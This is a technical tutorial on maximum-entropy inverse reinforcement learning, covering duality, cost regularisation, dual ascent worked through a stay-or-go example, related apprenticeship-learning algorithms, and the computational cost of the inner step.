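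In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues made the problem convex by changing the variables to the probabilities of whole action sequences given the states revealed so far. These variables are awkward to use when the horizon is infinite. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) formulates the infinite-horizon problem in terms of policies, attributes its nonconvexity to the matching constraint, and credits Zhou and colleagues (2018) with the switch to occupancies.

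The objective also has to be convex. Ho and Ermon prove this with the log-sum inequality, which implies that the entropy of the average of two occupancy measures is at least the average of their entropies. These two values are equal only if both occupancy measures give the same policy. By Syed and colleagues' theorem, the measures are then identical, so −H̄ is strictly convex over the valid occupancy measures. In the example, "always go" at (0, 1) and "always stay" at (10, 0) both have zero entropy, while their midpoint (5, 0.5) has an entropy of 1.68.

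Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any strictly convex penalty on the action probabilities in each state, not only the entropy-based one, becomes a strictly convex function of the occupancy measure.

### Strong duality and the expert's policy

Strong duality here involves two separate claims, that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value and that some cost function attains the dual optimum.

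The primal and dual problems always have the same optimal value. The valid occupancy measures form a closed and bounded convex set, and L is convex in ρ and linear in c, so by Sion's minimax theorem the order of the minimum and maximum doesn't matter. If the maximum over c is taken first, it is infinite for every ρ other than ρ_E. The minimum over ρ is therefore −H̄(ρ_E), the primal optimum.

Slater's condition guarantees that an optimal cost exists. Only ρ_E satisfies the matching constraints, so the condition requires ρ_E to lie in the relative interior of the valid set. This means the expert must take every available action with positive probability in every state that any policy can reach. Ziebart and colleagues similarly assumed in 2010 that the constraints were achievable and the distribution had full support.

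Ho and Ermon's main result, Corollary 3.2.1, is that without a penalty on the cost, running entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on the recovered cost gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. One reviewer called their proof "quite sloppy" for not stating Slater's condition, and the published version still justifies strong duality by convexity alone. The corollary is correct anyway, because it assumes that an optimal cost exists.

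Let c̃ be an optimal cost. By strong duality, ρ_E minimises L(ρ, c̃), and it is the only minimiser because L is strictly convex in ρ. The terms of L that involve ρ are the objective of reinforcement learning on c̃, so reinforcement learning must return ρ_E, and with it the expert's policy. Without strict convexity, ρ_E could be one of many minimisers, as in the example where going cost exactly ten times as much as staying.

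Ho and Ermon prove these results for finite sets of states and actions, but their experiments use continuous ones. Another reviewer said it was unclear whether the theory fully applies to the continuous case.

The argument extends to some related problems. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same change of variables to prove strong duality for entropy-regularised problems with additional constraints, under an assumption that guarantees Slater's condition. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend the argument to games with so many players that each responds only to the distribution of the whole population. They use long-run average reward instead of discounted reward, so they must assume that every policy settles into a unique long-run pattern of visits. The problem is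 again convex in occupancies and has no duality gap.

However, the discount factor must be known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, and proves that strong duality fails. If γ is a variable, the flow constraints contain products of γ and the occupancies, so they are no longer linear.

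### The example solved exactly

The example has two matching constraints, one for each action. One is redundant because the flow constraint already determines the number of goes from the number of stays, so we can set the cost of "go" to 0 without loss of generality. Let c be the cost of "stay".

For a given c, the inner problem is to find the policy with the highest entropy minus cost. Let V be the soft value of state A, which is the best achievable sum of entropy minus cost from A onwards. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of what follows from it. That is −c + 0.9V for staying and 0 for going, so

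V = log( exp(−c + 0.9V) + 1 ),

and the learner goes with probability exp(−V).

To match the expert, the learner must go half the time, so V = log 2 = 0.693. The two exponents must then be equal, which means −c + 0.9V = 0. The optimal cost of staying is therefore

c = 0.9 log 2 = 0.624.

The dual function is g(c) = −V − 0.909c, where 0.909 is the expert's discounted number of stays. At the optimal cost, it equals −0.693 − 0.567 = −1.260. The primal value, the negative of the expert's causal entropy, is also −1.260. As weak duality requires, other costs give lower values, such as g(0) = −1.802 and g(1) = −1.343.

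The multiplier is, as usual, a rate of change. If the expert stayed slightly more often, its causal entropy would rise by about 0.624 per additional discounted stay. An agent rewarded for causal entropy would therefore stay more often than the expert unless each stay had a cost of the same amount.

If the cost of "go" is not fixed, any pair of costs with

c(stay) − 0.1 c(go) = 0.624

is optimal. The left side is the extra discounted cost of staying once before going. A cost of 0.693 for both actions works equally well. The made-up costs of 1 and 3 used earlier give an extra cost of 0.7, under which the learner would stay 47% of the time.

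Sampling error in the estimated occupancies causes error in the recovered cost. The estimates from the four episodes used earlier correspond to staying 44% of the time, so the recovered cost of staying is 0.766, about 23% too high.

### When no cost is large enough

Now let the expert stay with some other probability p. The same algebra gives an optimal cost of

c = −log p + 0.1 log(1 − p).

| Expert's chance of staying | Optimal cost of staying |
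|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.624 |
| 0.1 | 2.292 |
| 0.01 | 4.604 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 |

Each tenfold drop in the chance of staying adds about 2.3 to the cost, which grows without limit as that chance approaches 0. If the expert never stays, its behaviour has no randomness, so the primal value is 0. The dual function approaches 0 as the cost rises, with g(5) = −0.007 and g(10) = −0.00005. The two problems still have the same value, but no finite cost attains it in the dual, so there is no cost to recover.

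The cause is the slope of the negative entropy −H̄ with respect to ρ(s,a), which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate to be log π(a | s). This slope falls to minus infinity as the action's probability goes to zero, so a little randomness is always worth some finite cost, and only an infinite cost could rule an action out completely.

Limited data can cause this problem for any expert, not only deterministic ones. If the expert stays 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five recorded episodes contain no stays, in which case the estimated cost of staying would be infinite. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the data. Matching the data exactly would force the learner to avoid all of them, whether or not the expert does.

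### Penalties on the cost become measures of mismatch

The remedy is regularisation, which means subtracting a convex penalty ψ(c) from the dual objective. Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 describes what this does to the primal problem. It uses the convex conjugate of ψ, defined as

ψ*(x) = maximum over c of Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c).

The penalised problem in terms of occupancies is

maximise over c, minimise over ρ: −H̄(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ [ ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ] c(s,a).

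The expression is convex in ρ and concave in c, so the maximum and minimum can again change places. For a fixed ρ, the maximum over c of the last two terms is, by definition, the conjugate at ρ − ρ_E. What remains is

minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

Penalising the cost therefore replaces exact matching with a penalty on mismatch. The optimal cost and policy form a saddle point of the expression above. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost, and reinforcement learning on that cost finds the policy. Strict convexity again guarantees that this policy is the one that minimises the mismatch penalty minus the entropy.

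A weaker penalty allows higher costs and makes the learner match the expert more closely, as a quadratic penalty shows. With the cost of going kept at 0, let ψ(c) = kc²/2, where c is the cost of staying. If the learner stays x more times than the expert, xc − kc²/2 is largest at c = x/k, so the conjugate is x²/(2k). For the expert who never stays, k = 0.1 gives a cost of 1.83 and a learner that stays 16% of the time, while k = 0.01 gives a cost of 3.41 and a learner that stays 3% of the time.

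Ziebart and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the constraints could hold within a small tolerance ε instead of exactly. In this framework, that means adding a penalty of ε|c| on each cost c, whose conjugate is zero when the mismatch is at most ε and infinite otherwise. For the expert who never stays, a tolerance of 0.05 discounted stays limits the cost of staying to 3.03.

### Three choices of penalty

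A constant penalty ψ has the same effect as no penalty, so we can set ψ = 0. Then ψ*(x) is the supremum of Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) over all costs c. If x is zero everywhere, the supremum is zero. If any entry of x is non-zero, a cost of the same sign at that entry can make the sum arbitrarily large. The penalty for mismatch, ψ*, is therefore either zero or infinite, so the occupancy measures must match exactly, which gives Corollary 3.2.1 as a special case. Exact matching imposes one constraint for each state-action pair, which Ho and Ermon consider intractable in large environments.

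**A restricted cost class** allows only costs in some convex set. The penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, and the conjugate is the largest difference in expected cost between learner and expert that any allowed cost can produce. If costs are weighted sums of features, this difference is w · [μ(π) − μ(expert)], where μ stands for feature expectations. The measure of mismatch then depends on which weights are allowed:

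- If the length of w is at most 1, the best w points in the direction of the gap. The mismatch is the Euclidean distance between the feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.
- If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, it is best to put all the weight on one feature. The mismatch is the learner's excess on its worst feature, as in the method of Syed and colleagues.

The earlier learner that stays 52% of the time is at a Euclidean distance of 0.069 from the expert, and it exceeds the expert most on stays, by 0.068. With non-negative weights, we assume that every feature is undesirable, so a learner that has less of every feature than the expert is not penalised.

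These classes have far fewer unknowns than a completely free cost and need less data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. With two features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, about 14,000 trajectories of 42 steps are enough to bring the learner's objective within 0.1 of the expert's with 95% confidence. The 0.1 is measured with occupancies scaled to sum to 1, and the guarantee requires the true cost to be in the class.

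A class that is too small leads to poor imitation. Let the two features in the example count stays and goes, and limit the length of w to 1. The extra cost of staying once before going can then be at most 1.005. The original expert needs only 0.624, so the learner matches it exactly. But an expert that stays 10% of the time needs 2.292, so the learner can't match it and stays 35% of the time instead. Raising the limit to 2.3 would fix this, but no limit, however large, can make up for missing features.

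**The adversarial penalty** allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and adapts to the expert's data. It is

ψ(c) = Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), where g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ),

and it is infinite if any cost is zero or above. The function g is smallest at x = −0.693 and grows without limit as x approaches 0. A cost function therefore incurs a large penalty if it assigns a cost near zero, the highest value allowed, to something the expert often does.

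To find the conjugate, substitute ψ into the definition with x = ρ − ρ_E. The terms −ρ_E c and +ρ_E c cancel, which leaves a separate problem for each state-action pair:

maximise over c < 0: ρ c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ).

Now let D = eᶜ, which lies between 0 and 1. The problem becomes

maximise over D: ρ log D + ρ_E log(1 − D).

This is the objective for training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the learner instead of the expert. The best answer is D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E), and the corresponding cost is log D. Substituting it back gives, up to a constant,

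KL(ρ ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), where m = (ρ + ρ_E)/2.

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The sum is Ho and Ermon's version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is twice the usual one and is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal. The constant is the same for every policy only if all occupancies have the same total, so in the stay-or-go example they have to include visits to the "episode over" state.

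This penalty also keeps the cost of actions missing from the data finite. Where ρ_E is zero, the best cost rises towards 0 but no further.

Ho and Ermon point out that this method, unlike restricted linear classes, can imitate any expert exactly, but whether it does depends on λ, their weight on the entropy term. Near an exact match, the Jensen–Shannon divergence barely changes while entropy still does, so any positive λ usually moves the learner away from the expert. In the example, the learner stays 66% of the time instead of 50% when λ = 1, and 53% when λ = 0.1.

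Without the entropy term, the learner can match the expert exactly, but the cost can't be recovered. Once they match, the discriminator can do no better than D = 1/2, so every state-action pair has a cost of −0.693 and every policy is equally good. With a small positive λ, the cost still contains some information. The extra cost of staying once before going, divided by λ, is 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.56 at λ = 0.1, and it approaches the exact 0.624 as λ shrinks. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks, which suits their aim of learning a policy but makes the final discriminator a poor estimate of what the expert wants.

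## Running dual ascent step by step

Dual ascent on the maximum-entropy problem needs the transition probabilities, an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure, a step size and a first guess at the costs, which can be zero everywhere. Ziebart and colleagues published the original algorithm in 2008, and Ziebart and colleagues adapted it to causal entropy in 2010. Each round has five steps:

1. Solve for the soft value of every state under the current costs.
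2. Read off the policy from the soft values.
3. Roll the policy forward from the start distribution to get its occupancy measure.
4. Subtract the expert's occupancy measure.
5. Add the difference, times the step size, to the costs.

The first three steps make up the inner step, and the last two make up the outer step. If the costs are weighted sums of features, the weights replace the cost table and feature expectations replace occupancies.

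### The soft Bellman recursion

Let Q(s,a) be the soft value of taking action a in state s, which is minus the immediate cost plus the discounted soft value of the next state:

Q(s,a) = −c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′).

The Q* used in Bayesian inference was a cost, so it had the opposite sign.

Suppose we already know V for the next states. In state s, the agent chooses action probabilities to maximise

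Σₐ π(a | s) [ Q(s,a) − log π(a | s) ],

which is the average soft value of its actions plus the entropy of the choice. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we attach a multiplier κ to that constraint. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

Q(s,a) − log π(a | s) − 1 − κ = 0.

The difference Q(s,a) − log π(a | s) is therefore the same for every action. The objective is an average of this difference over actions, so it has the same value, which is by definition V(s). It follows that

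π(a | s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) ),

and since the probabilities sum to 1,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

This is the soft Bellman recursion, in which the log of the sum of exponentials acts as a soft maximum. For two actions worth 3 and 0 it gives 3.05, slightly more than the value of the better action, and for two actions worth 0 it gives 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

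If the task has a fixed length, one pass backwards from the last time step solves the recursion. Otherwise, we start from any guess at V and apply the recursion repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a unique solution. In the stay-or-go example with both costs at zero, starting from V = 0 gives 0.693, 1.053, 1.275, 1.423 and so on, approaching 1.802. Every round of dual ascent repeats this calculation with new costs.

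The 2008 algorithm averages exp(V) over the possible next states, whereas the 2010 algorithm averages V itself. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a soft value of 0 or to one with a soft value of −4. The 2010 average is −2. The 2008 rule takes the log of the average of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−4) ≈ 0.018, which is −0.67, so the bad outcome lowers the result much less. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled agent seek risk. Ziebart and colleagues had offered the 2008 rule as an approximation for environments where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and the two rules agree when outcomes are deterministic.

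Rolling the policy forward is simpler. Let Dₜ(s) be the discounted probability of being in state s at time t. Then D₀ is the start distribution, and

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = γ Σₛ,ₐ Dₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s,a).

Summing Dₜ(s) over time and multiplying by π(a | s) gives the occupancy measure. With both costs at zero, the learner in the example goes with probability exp(−1.802) = 0.165 and stays with probability 0.835. Its discounted visits to A total 1 + 0.752 + 0.565 + … = 4.025, so its stay occupancy is 3.361, which is 2.452 more than the expert's 0.909.

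### Why the gradient is only a subtraction

Changing a cost affects the dual function g by changing both the penalty for the current violation and the learner's policy. By the envelope theorem, the effect of the policy change drops out of the gradient. The policy already minimises the Lagrangian, so a small change to it makes no first-order difference.

A short argument proves this. Let ρ* be the learner's occupancy measure at cost c. At any other cost c′, ρ* is still a valid choice, though perhaps not the best one, so

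g(c′) ≤ L(ρ*, c′) = g(c) + Σₛ,ₐ [ ρ*(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ] [ c′(s,a) − c(s,a) ].

The right side is linear in c′, equals g at c and is never below g. The entropy term makes the minimiser unique, so g is differentiable. A differentiable function has only one such linear bound, its tangent, so the gradient of g at c is ρ* − ρ_E. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* gives the corresponding result for entropy-regularised problems with other constraints, where the gradient consists of the constraint values at the optimal policy.

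For example, raising the cost of staying from 0 to 0.01 makes the learner stay about 0.09 fewer times. This response changes g by less than 0.0005, while the direct effect is 0.01 × 2.452, or about 0.025. Halving the increase would halve the direct effect but quarter the effect of the response.

### Losses that need a derivative through the policy

The shortcut works because the inner and outer steps share one objective, the Lagrangian. Some methods instead evaluate the learner with a separate loss F, such as its squared distance from the expert's trajectory. The inner solution doesn't minimise F, so the gradient has to account for how the policy changes with the cost function.

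Let θ be the policy's parameters and J(θ,c) the inner objective. At the inner solution, the derivative of J with respect to θ is zero, and it must remain zero as c changes. Differentiating that condition gives

dθ/dc = −(J_θθ)⁻¹ J_θc,

where J_θθ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy parameters and J_θc contains the mixed derivatives. Multiplying by the derivative of F with respect to θ gives the outer gradient. This is implicit differentiation, and *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the formula for inverse reinforcement learning. If F were the Lagrangian, its derivative with respect to θ would be zero and the whole term would vanish.

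In the example, let F be half the squared difference between the learner's probability of staying, p, and the expert's 0.5. The cost and the probability satisfy c = −log p + 0.1 log(1 − p), so

dp/dc = −1 / ( 1/p + 0.1/(1 − p) ).

At a cost of zero this is −0.554, and the gradient of F is 0.335 × (−0.554) = −0.186. Descending on F therefore raises the cost, as dual ascent does. But F is not convex in the cost. If the cost of staying starts at 10, the learner almost never stays, and the gradient of F is only 0.00002. The dual gradient there is −0.909, which is still large enough for dual ascent to bring the cost down.

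Two common ways to get the derivative are differentiating through the inner optimiser's updates and implicit differentiation. Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, use the first. Their loss is the squared distance between predicted and demonstrated keypoints, which are tracked positions in camera images of a robot arm. *BC-IRL* (2023) also differentiates through the policy update, with a behavioural-cloning loss. This method has to keep track of every inner update, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the memory and computation prohibitive when the inner solver takes tens of iterations. They use implicit differentiation instead.

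Cao and colleagues also criticise squared trajectory error as a loss because it treats the noise at each time step as independent. An expert who reacts to what has just happened carries the effects of one disturbance into later steps, so the recovered cost is biased. They propose comparing the learner's and expert's feedback rules instead of their trajectories.

In simulation, Das and colleagues found that their method converged while Abbeel and Ng's oscillated between good and bad solutions, a difference they attribute to differentiating through the inner step. This result doesn't show that maximum-entropy dual ascent needs that derivative, because its gradient is already exact. Abbeel and Ng's method has no entropy term, so a small change in the cost function can switch the learner to a completely different policy.

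Entropy regularisation also simplifies the gradient for other outer losses. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses the closed form of the entropy-regularised policy to remove the matrix of second derivatives from the outer gradient.

### Dual ascent as maximum likelihood

One could also choose the cost that makes the expert's observed actions most probable. This gives the same algorithm. Weight each log-probability by the expert's occupancy and substitute log π = Q − V:

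Σ ρ_E(s,a) log π(a | s) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ −c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − V(s) ].

The expert's occupancies satisfy the flow constraints. Multiplying each constraint by V(s) and adding them up shows that the terms containing V reduce to minus the average soft value at the start. What remains is

−Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) − Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a),

which is the dual function g(c). At a cost of zero in the example, the log-likelihood is 0.909 × log 0.835 + 0.909 × log 0.165 = −1.802, the same as the dual value.

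Gleave and Toyer prove that the two gradients agree when rewards are linear in their parameters. They call the objective a discounted likelihood because it weights a choice at time t by γᵗ. The weights make a small difference on the four recorded episodes used earlier, where ordinary maximum likelihood gives a stay cost of 0.791 and discounted counts give 0.766.

The likelihood view also extends to costs produced by a neural network. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum over state-action pairs of the occupancy difference times the derivative of that pair's cost with respect to the network's parameters. With linear costs, g is concave in the weights, so, as Ziebart and colleagues point out, standard gradient methods reach the maximum-likelihood weights. With a neural network, neither this guarantee nor the feature-matching justification holds, although Gleave and Toyer say the method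 still seems to work well.

The equivalence can fail with limited data. If an action succeeds half the time but happened to succeed in seven of ten demonstrations, the observed frequencies violate the flow constraints. Likelihood depends only on the expert's choices, so this luck only adds noise. Exact matching also requires the learner to reproduce the lucky outcomes. If no policy can do so, the dual function is unbounded above and the costs grow without limit. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues suggest first fitting the model to the observed frequencies, then running the fitted policy in the known environment to estimate those frequencies more accurately.

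### The example, round by round

We now run the algorithm on the stay-or-go example. The cost of going is fixed at 0, the cost of staying starts at 0, and the step size is 0.2.

| Round | Cost of staying | Chance of staying | Stay occupancy | Gradient | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.835 | 3.361 | 2.452 | −1.802 |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.564 | 1.144 | 0.235 | −1.275 |
| 2 | 0.537 | 0.541 | 1.053 | 0.144 | −1.266 |
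| 3 | 0.566 | 0.527 | 1.002 | 0.093 | −1.263 |
| limit | 0.624 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0 | −1.260 |

The first update covers 79% of the distance to the optimal cost. Progress then slows, and it takes eight updates to get within 0.01 of it. The dual value settles much sooner than the cost, so if the aim is to recover the cost, the remaining occupancy gap is a better guide to when to stop than a nearly flat dual value.

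Progress is uneven because the curvature of g changes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the first three derivatives of the optimal value for linear rewards. In the example, the size of the second derivative of g is the learner's discounted visits to A times the variance in expected discounted stays between choosing to stay and choosing to go. At a cost of zero, choosing to stay leads to 4.025 expected discounted stays, counting the current one, while choosing to go leads to none. The variance is 2.23, and multiplying it by 4.025 visits gives a curvature of 9.0, compared with 1.5 at the optimal cost.

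Near the optimum, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 1.5 × the step size, which is about 0.7 for a step size of 0.2. A step size of 0.67 would remove nearly all the error in one update, and a step size above 1.33 would make the error grow.

Standard guarantees for a constant step size depend on the dual's largest curvature anywhere, usually written L. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) needs a finite L for this reason. Alkır and colleagues prove that, in their average-reward games, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round for any step size up to 1/L. In the example, L is about 15.6, so 1/L is 0.064. This step size is safe but slow, removing only about 10% of the error per round near the optimum. It is usually better to start with a larger step size and reduce it whenever the dual value falls.

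If both costs can change, the starting point also affects which pair of costs they converge to, but not the resulting policy. Because of the flow constraint, the gradient for going is always −0.1 times the gradient for staying. Costs that start at zero therefore converge to 0.618 for staying and −0.062 for going, which is the pair with the smallest squared length among those that are equally good.

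Ziebart and colleagues applied the 2008 algorithm to a Pittsburgh road network with more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes by 22 features, including miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. Each destination defined a separate decision process, but all trips shared one set of weights. Besides the penalties for roads and turns, they learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes with many short roads. Their updates multiplied each weight by an exponential of the gap instead of adding the gap to it.

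### Two older iterative methods

Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for matching features in 2004. The first finds the weights under which the expert beats all previous policies by the largest margin, which requires solving a quadratic program in every round. The second, the projection method, avoids this. With costs in place of rewards, it works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and let μ̄ be its feature expectations.
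2. Set the cost weights to μ̄ minus the expert's feature expectations.
3. Find an optimal policy for these costs and compute its feature expectations.
4. Move μ̄ towards them in a straight line, stopping at the point closest to the expert's.
5. Return to step 2, unless μ̄ is within ε of the expert's feature expectations.

The output is a mixture of the policies found along the way. For k features between 0 and 1, both algorithms finish after a number of rounds of order

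k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ) ε) ).

On 128-by-128 grids with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng found that the two converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead.

In the stay-or-go example, if the method starts with the policy that always stays, whose feature expectations are (10, 0), the cost weights are 9.09 for staying and −0.91 for going. The optimal policy is then to always go, which has feature expectations (0, 1). The expert's feature expectations lie on the line between these two points, so the cost weights become zero and the method finishes after one planning problem. It returns the agent described earlier, which tosses a weighted coin once and then either always stays or always goes.

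*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the problem as a zero-sum game. One player picks a policy to minimise its cost relative to the expert's, and the other picks feature weights to maximise that relative cost. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the user has to know which features are undesirable. Each round of the algorithm, MWAL, finds an optimal policy for the current weights. It then multiplies each weight by an exponential factor that grows with the learner's excess over the expert on that feature, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. After the last round, MWAL returns an even mixture of all the policies.

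If planning and estimation are exact and the true cost is a weighted sum of the features, this many rounds are enough to bring the learner's cost to at most ε above the expert's:

81 ln k / (2 (1 − γ)² ε²).

Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples this number, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows more than a hundredfold. The learner can also outperform the expert by having less of the undesirable features. Setting the expert's feature expectations to zero gives a version that needs no expert and finds the policy with the best worst-case cost.

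Both bounds describe worst cases. For the example, with ε = 0.1, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 281,000 rounds. With their prescribed update size, the learner chooses "always go" for roughly the first 41,000 rounds, until the cost of staying has fallen to a tenth of the cost of going. After that, it chooses "always stay" in about one round in eleven. The final mixture has 0.77 discounted stays and 0.92 discounted goes, close to the expert's 0.909 of each. The weights hover around 0.09 for staying and 0.91 for going, where every policy has the same cost.

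### Which player learns gradually

In the game view, we can recognise dual ascent by which player updates gradually. That player uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The other player best-responds, meaning that it fully solves its own problem given the first player's current choice. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) calls a method dual if the cost player updates gradually and the policy player best-responds, and primal if the roles are reversed.

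Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is dual ascent in the strict sense. Each iteration solves the inner problem exactly to get the policy, then moves the costs a small step along the gradient of g. MWAL also alternates between solving for a policy and updating the costs, but its dual function has kinks because it has no entropy term. The violation still gives a linear upper bound on the dual function, but a step along it can lower the dual value, so the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, not to the last one.

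Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, classify maximum entropy as dual but MWAL as primal. In Syed and Schapire's pseudocode for MWAL, however, the policy is optimal for the current weights and the weights change gradually, which makes MWAL dual by Swamy and colleagues' definition. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, describe the roles of the policy and weights the same way as the pseudocode.

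Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection method, which only resembles dual ascent, is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. This algorithm minimises a convex function over a convex set by solving a linear problem in each round and moving part of the way towards the solution. Here the function is the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, and the linear problem is ordinary planning.

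The two methods differ in how they combine past violations. Dual ascent starting from zero adds them with equal weights, while the projection method averages them with weights chosen to bring the mixture as close as possible to the expert. If the projection method also used equal weights and there were no entropy term, the two would produce the same sequence of policies, because multiplying every cost by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is optimal.

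Zahavy and colleagues use this connection to speed up the projection method. Their version can also reduce the weight on policies from earlier rounds that no longer help. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε), whereas for no-regret methods such as MWAL it grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Maximum-entropy dual ascent avoids that limit in the stay-or-go example because entropy makes the dual function smooth and curved near its maximum.

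A primal method updates the policy gradually and chooses the cost function as a best response, the one that maximises the difference between the learner and the expert. Swamy and colleagues give a version that trains the policy on the average of all past cost functions, which keeps the latest one from changing the policy too much. Their version still solves a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, so reversing the roles of policy and cost doesn't remove the inner problem.

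## What the inner step costs, and how expert states reduce it

Each round of dual ascent updates the costs with a simple subtraction, but the soft values and the learner's occupancy measure must be computed first. In the stay-or-go example, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. In most applications, it takes nearly all of the computing time. The time depends mainly on the number of states and on whether the learner has a model of the environment.

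### Counting the multiplications

A sweep is one pass of the soft Bellman recursion over all the states. In a decision process with S states and A actions, where any action can lead to any state, a sweep averages the soft values of S possible next states for each of the SA state-action pairs. This takes S²A multiplications, or 400 million with 10,000 states and 4 actions.

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting that error a thousandfold takes n sweeps, where γⁿ = 0.001. That is 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 690 at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.999.

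Rolling the policy forward takes less computation. One can average the transition probabilities over the policy's actions once, after which each time step takes only S² multiplications. At γ = 0.99, stopping after 690 steps leaves out 0.1% of the discounted visits.

In many environments an action has only a few possible next states, so a program can skip the zero probabilities. The table compares the dense case with one where every action has five possible next states.

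| Multiplications | Any next state | Five next states |
|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 400 million | 200,000 |
| 690 sweeps | 276 billion | 138 million |
| Rolling the policy forward | 69 billion | 138 million |
| 200 outer steps | 69 trillion | 55 billion |

At ten billion multiplications per second, the dense version takes about two hours and the sparse one about six seconds. The sparse figure is a little low because it omits the 40,000 exponentials in each sweep, which may take longer than the 200,000 multiplications. Sparsity also saves memory, since the dense transition table has 400 million entries and takes up 3.2 gigabytes at double precision.

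These counts are for the slowest convergence that γ allows. Tasks that end by themselves usually converge faster. Near the solution of the stay-or-go example, each sweep multiplies the error by 0.9 times the chance of staying. At the optimal cost this factor is 0.45, so about 9 sweeps are enough, compared with the 66 calculated from γ alone.

Starting each round from the previous round's soft values also helps. If each cost changes by at most δ between rounds, each soft value changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the starting error shrinks as the costs change less. At γ = 0.99, every tenfold reduction in the starting error saves about 230 sweeps.

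Newton's method can replace the sweeps with a handful of linear systems. Solving each dense system takes about S³/3 multiplications, whatever the discount factor. With 100 states and 2 actions, that is about 330,000 per system, against 14 million for 690 sweeps. With 10,000 states, one system takes 330 billion, more than all 690 sweeps together, so Newton's method suits small problems and discount factors close to 1.

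### The nested fixed point algorithm

Economists have used the same nested loop since the 1980s. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep or replace a bus's engine. Replacement cost about $8,000 on average, but waiting risked a breakdown. Rust had Zurcher's replacement costs but no figures for the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down, so he inferred the combined operating costs from ten years of monthly decisions on 104 buses. In a footnote, he calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding the best replacement rule.

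Even the raw data contain some information about costs. Replacing an engine cost about 25% more on the newer buses than on the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust reasons that the newer buses' operating costs must have risen faster with mileage.

Rust's method is the nested fixed point algorithm. The outer loop searches for the cost parameters that make the observed decisions most probable, and the inner loop solves the whole dynamic programming problem for each candidate. The solution is called a "fixed point" because another sweep would leave its values unchanged. Rust's *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm* lists both contraction iterations (these sweeps) and Newton iterations among the techniques his software uses.

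Unlike maximum entropy, the model attributes apparently random choices to temporary shocks that the decision-maker responds to but the economist cannot see, such as an odd noise from an engine. If the shocks follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exponentials of soft values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the algorithm is then equivalent to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when rewards are linear in their features. Both methods need the full soft-value solution at every gradient step.

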